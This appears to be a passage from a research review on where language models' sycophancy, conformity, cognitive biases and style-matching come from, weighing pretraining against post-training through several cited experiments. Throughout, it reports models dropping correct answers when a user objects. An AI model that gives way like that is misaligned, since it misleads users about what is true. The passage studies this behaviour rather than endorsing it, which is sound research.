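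Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba (2026), in *When AI Says It Feels*, found another sign that the two situations differ. They trained five small models to express feelings, intentions and self-awareness, and a second version of each to do the opposite. When some questions included a user's opinion, the expressive versions of all five models gave slightly more correct answers. When the user objected afterwards, the expressive version of Llama changed its answer 2.9 percentage points more often, and Gemma's perhaps 1.6 points more often, but the three Qwen models showed no clear change. Ishikawa and colleagues infer that different mechanisms govern the two responses. The differences are too small to establish this on their own, but they fit the results from base models and the partly separate attention heads in Llama.

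### When does a model start giving way?

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages and found a less clear-cut result. They supplied the model's first answer, usually a verdict on a moral question, and then had the user disagree. In one case, the user had put peanuts in the cookies of a friend with a deadly nut allergy. To measure how often a model would have changed the verdict anyway, they also replaced the disagreement with a neutral message.

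In most lineages, models were susceptible to a user's disagreement before post-training. In OLMo-3 7B, the extra effect of disagreement rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 training steps, just after the developers added instruction-style data late in pretraining. But Apertus 8B changed little until supervised fine-tuning, although its pretraining text also included such data, and K2-Horizon was already susceptible at its earliest published checkpoint.

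These results seem to conflict with the finding that base models resist a bare objection. However, a model may defend a verdict less firmly if the experimenter supplied it, and moral verdicts differ from factual answers. Newer base models may also have been trained on many examples of assistants at work, so comparing a base model with an assistant no longer cleanly separates the effects of ordinary human writing from those of assistant training.

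Huang and Cai also recorded which questions made each model give way most. In models that went on to supervised fine-tuning, results from the pretrained model predicted little of this pattern. For Tülu-3 8B, results from its own preference-training stage removed 85% of the remaining error in predicting the final pattern, while results from another assistant built on the same base removed only 19%. If post-training only exposed a human pattern that the base model had learned from text, assistants with the same base should give way on mostly the same questions.

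### Where cognitive biases come from

Experiments on other biases suggest that pretraining plays a larger role. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) trained two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two collections of instructions, a method they call cross-tuning. They repeated the training with three random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples, and measured 32 biases.

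Models with the same base had more similar biases than models trained on the same instructions, which would not be expected if the instructions determined the biases. Itzhak and colleagues compared the two groupings using a silhouette score, which is near 0 when groups overlap and 1 when they are completely separate. The score was 0.104 when models were grouped by base, 0.028 when grouped by instructions and 0.014 when grouped at random. The groups still overlapped a great deal, but the higher score for base was statistically significant, and a similar comparison between Llama 2 and Mistral models had the same result.

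One test measured belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On valid arguments, both base models scored close to zero. After their original fine-tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 0.50, where a positive score means a humanlike bias. Most of the models kept the sign associated with their base model, even when fine-tuned on the other model's instructions. Pretraining seems to have left a disposition that became visible only after fine-tuning. We can't tell how much of it came from the pretraining text, because OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture.

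Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, directly compared base models and assistants with people. Their collection of psychology experiments includes nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 participants. Base models predicted these responses better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. The average difference was small ($d$ = 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions), but it grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

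If models became humanlike mainly because raters rewarded humanlike behaviour, post-training should have improved these predictions. The result instead suggests that most of the resemblance comes from learning to predict human text. It does not show whether that learning produced a humanlike process, and it concerns psychology experiments in general rather than persuasion. Post-training does not always reduce the resemblance, since further training on human choices increased it in Centaur.

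### Matching the other speaker's style

Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, tested whether models match another speaker's style, as people often do, by having 16 of them take over one speaker's part in existing dialogues. They scored similarity in length, for example, as

$$1-\frac{|a-b|}{a+b}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the lengths of two successive turns. A 15-word reply to a 10-word remark scores 0.8.

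In 62.5% of comparisons, the model's reply was closer in length to the other speaker's remark than the original human reply was, and in 79% it reused more of the other speaker's words. Base models generally matched the other speaker more than assistants did, although assistants repeated more names. Some of the matching was accidental. For example, the largest Llama base model seldom used words like "some", whether or not the other speaker had just used one, so its replies often matched remarks that contained none.

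Blevins and colleagues trace the models' behaviour to pretraining, which rewards a model for continuing a document in a consistent style. They argue that people adapt for social and communicative reasons instead. This is a plausible case of similar behaviour with different causes, but they did not test the explanation by changing the training objective. The models also tended to match the earlier turns of the speaker they were playing more closely than the other speaker's, as people do with their own turns. Playing a character would produce this pattern, but merely copying recent text would not.

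### Learning a belief from its symptoms

*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment that makes it harder to draw a sharp line between imitation and mechanism. The experiment starts from Aaron Beck's theory of how people think about themselves, which underlies cognitive behavioural therapy. In this theory, a core belief such as "I am incapable" affects a person's immediate reactions as well as what they notice, how they explain events and how they cope.

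Wu and colleagues used another language model to write short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, from the perspective of someone with one of six beliefs about themselves: that they are worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the opposite of one of these. They trained ten assistants with between 1.7 and 70 billion weights on these reactions, one belief at a time. Each belief had about 343 reactions, at most 1.2% of which contained a word that named the belief.

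The researchers then gave the models an inventory of 96 situations written by clinicians, each with one possible reply per belief. They looked at five kinds of question that the training had not covered: statements about the self, rules for living, coping, attention and memory, and explanations of events. The models chose the trained belief on between 31% and 41% of questions, up from 17%. Neither a general shift towards negative or positive replies nor similarity between the replies and the training text fully explained this rise.

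Some unrelated behaviour changed too. Compared with versions of the same model trained on the opposite belief, versions trained on the reactions of someone who felt incapable were more likely to stop trying when told that an answer was wrong. They also gave 2.7 to 5.6 times as much probability to "I don't know" when the researchers added it as an option to factual questions that both versions could answer correctly. Models trained to react as if they were worthless were less likely to state a need of their own.

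Training the model to reproduce one kind of text also changed its answers to factual questions. Learning only which reactions follow which events should not have had that effect, so the training altered something that affects several kinds of behaviour. Similarly, a model that learned to reproduce human deference might acquire a more general process that governs when it defers.

But Wu and colleagues reproduced the behavioural effects in models without this training, using only prompts, in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model. The prompts described a belief in a sentence or a short character description, sometimes with examples. The exceptions were saying "I don't know" and stopping after an error, both in Qwen3-8B. The training may therefore have selected a character that the model could already play. All ten models had learned from human writing before the experiment, probably including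 how insecure people behave.

The results also matched Beck's theory only partly. The trained beliefs hardly depended on the situation, whereas the theory predicts that a belief about competence matters most when competence is at stake. The theory's categories did not fit people especially well either. Among 515 adults, those who chose a reply about being worthless in one part of the inventory were almost as likely to choose a different negative belief in another part as to choose the same one.

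On persuasion, none of the beliefs reliably changed how much the models conformed to a user's wrong answer. When a user objected to an answer, the versions of Llama 3.1 8B with negative beliefs changed it 11 to 47 percentage points more often than those with positive beliefs, but the Qwen and Gemma models hardly differed. So a model's low opinion of itself, in this functional sense, is not a general cause of its conformity.

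### Training without examples of persuasion

The decisive experiment would train a model on text from which the human examples had been removed. None of the training studies above did this. Itzhak and colleagues considered pretraining the same model on different collections of text, but called this "costly and unrealistic".

An experimenter could train several copies of a small model from scratch. One would learn from ordinary text, and another from the same text with social psychology removed, including textbooks and popular accounts. A third would also lack episodes in which people give way to experts, groups or their own earlier commitments. Other copies would lose an equal amount of unrelated text, to show the effect of having less data. All the copies would need the same post-training, with examples of deference removed.

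The psychology literature would be much easier to remove from the training data than the episodes of deference themselves, because patients take their doctors' advice and juries believe witnesses in all kinds of writing. A filter strict enough to catch every case would also delete much of the text from which a model could learn who knows what. If the authority effect then disappeared, the reason might be that the model had not learned what a professor is.

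Changing the outcomes of the episodes would avoid this problem. People would defer to experts equally often in two versions of the text, but the experts would usually be right in the first and wrong in the second. A model that had only learned to copy deference should favour experts equally after training on either version, while one that weighed reliability should favour them less after training on the second.

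A simpler but partial test would use a model trained only on text from before 1950, which predates the experiments of Asch, Milgram and Cialdini. If that model showed an authority effect, recall of those studies could not explain it. But the model might still have learned to link titles with agreement from sermons, advertisements and novels about swindlers. The persuasion and conformity experiments described so far all used models trained on modern text.

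A first attempt might not need a full-sized model or a complete training run. Huang and Cai cite a study of OLMo-2 in which a suggested answer began to influence the model within the first few billion tokens of pretraining, a tiny fraction of the total. Sensitivity to who made the suggestion might take longer to develop. So an experimenter would need to train the copies at least until the one trained on ordinary text gave more weight to a professor's suggestion than to an unreliable stranger's.
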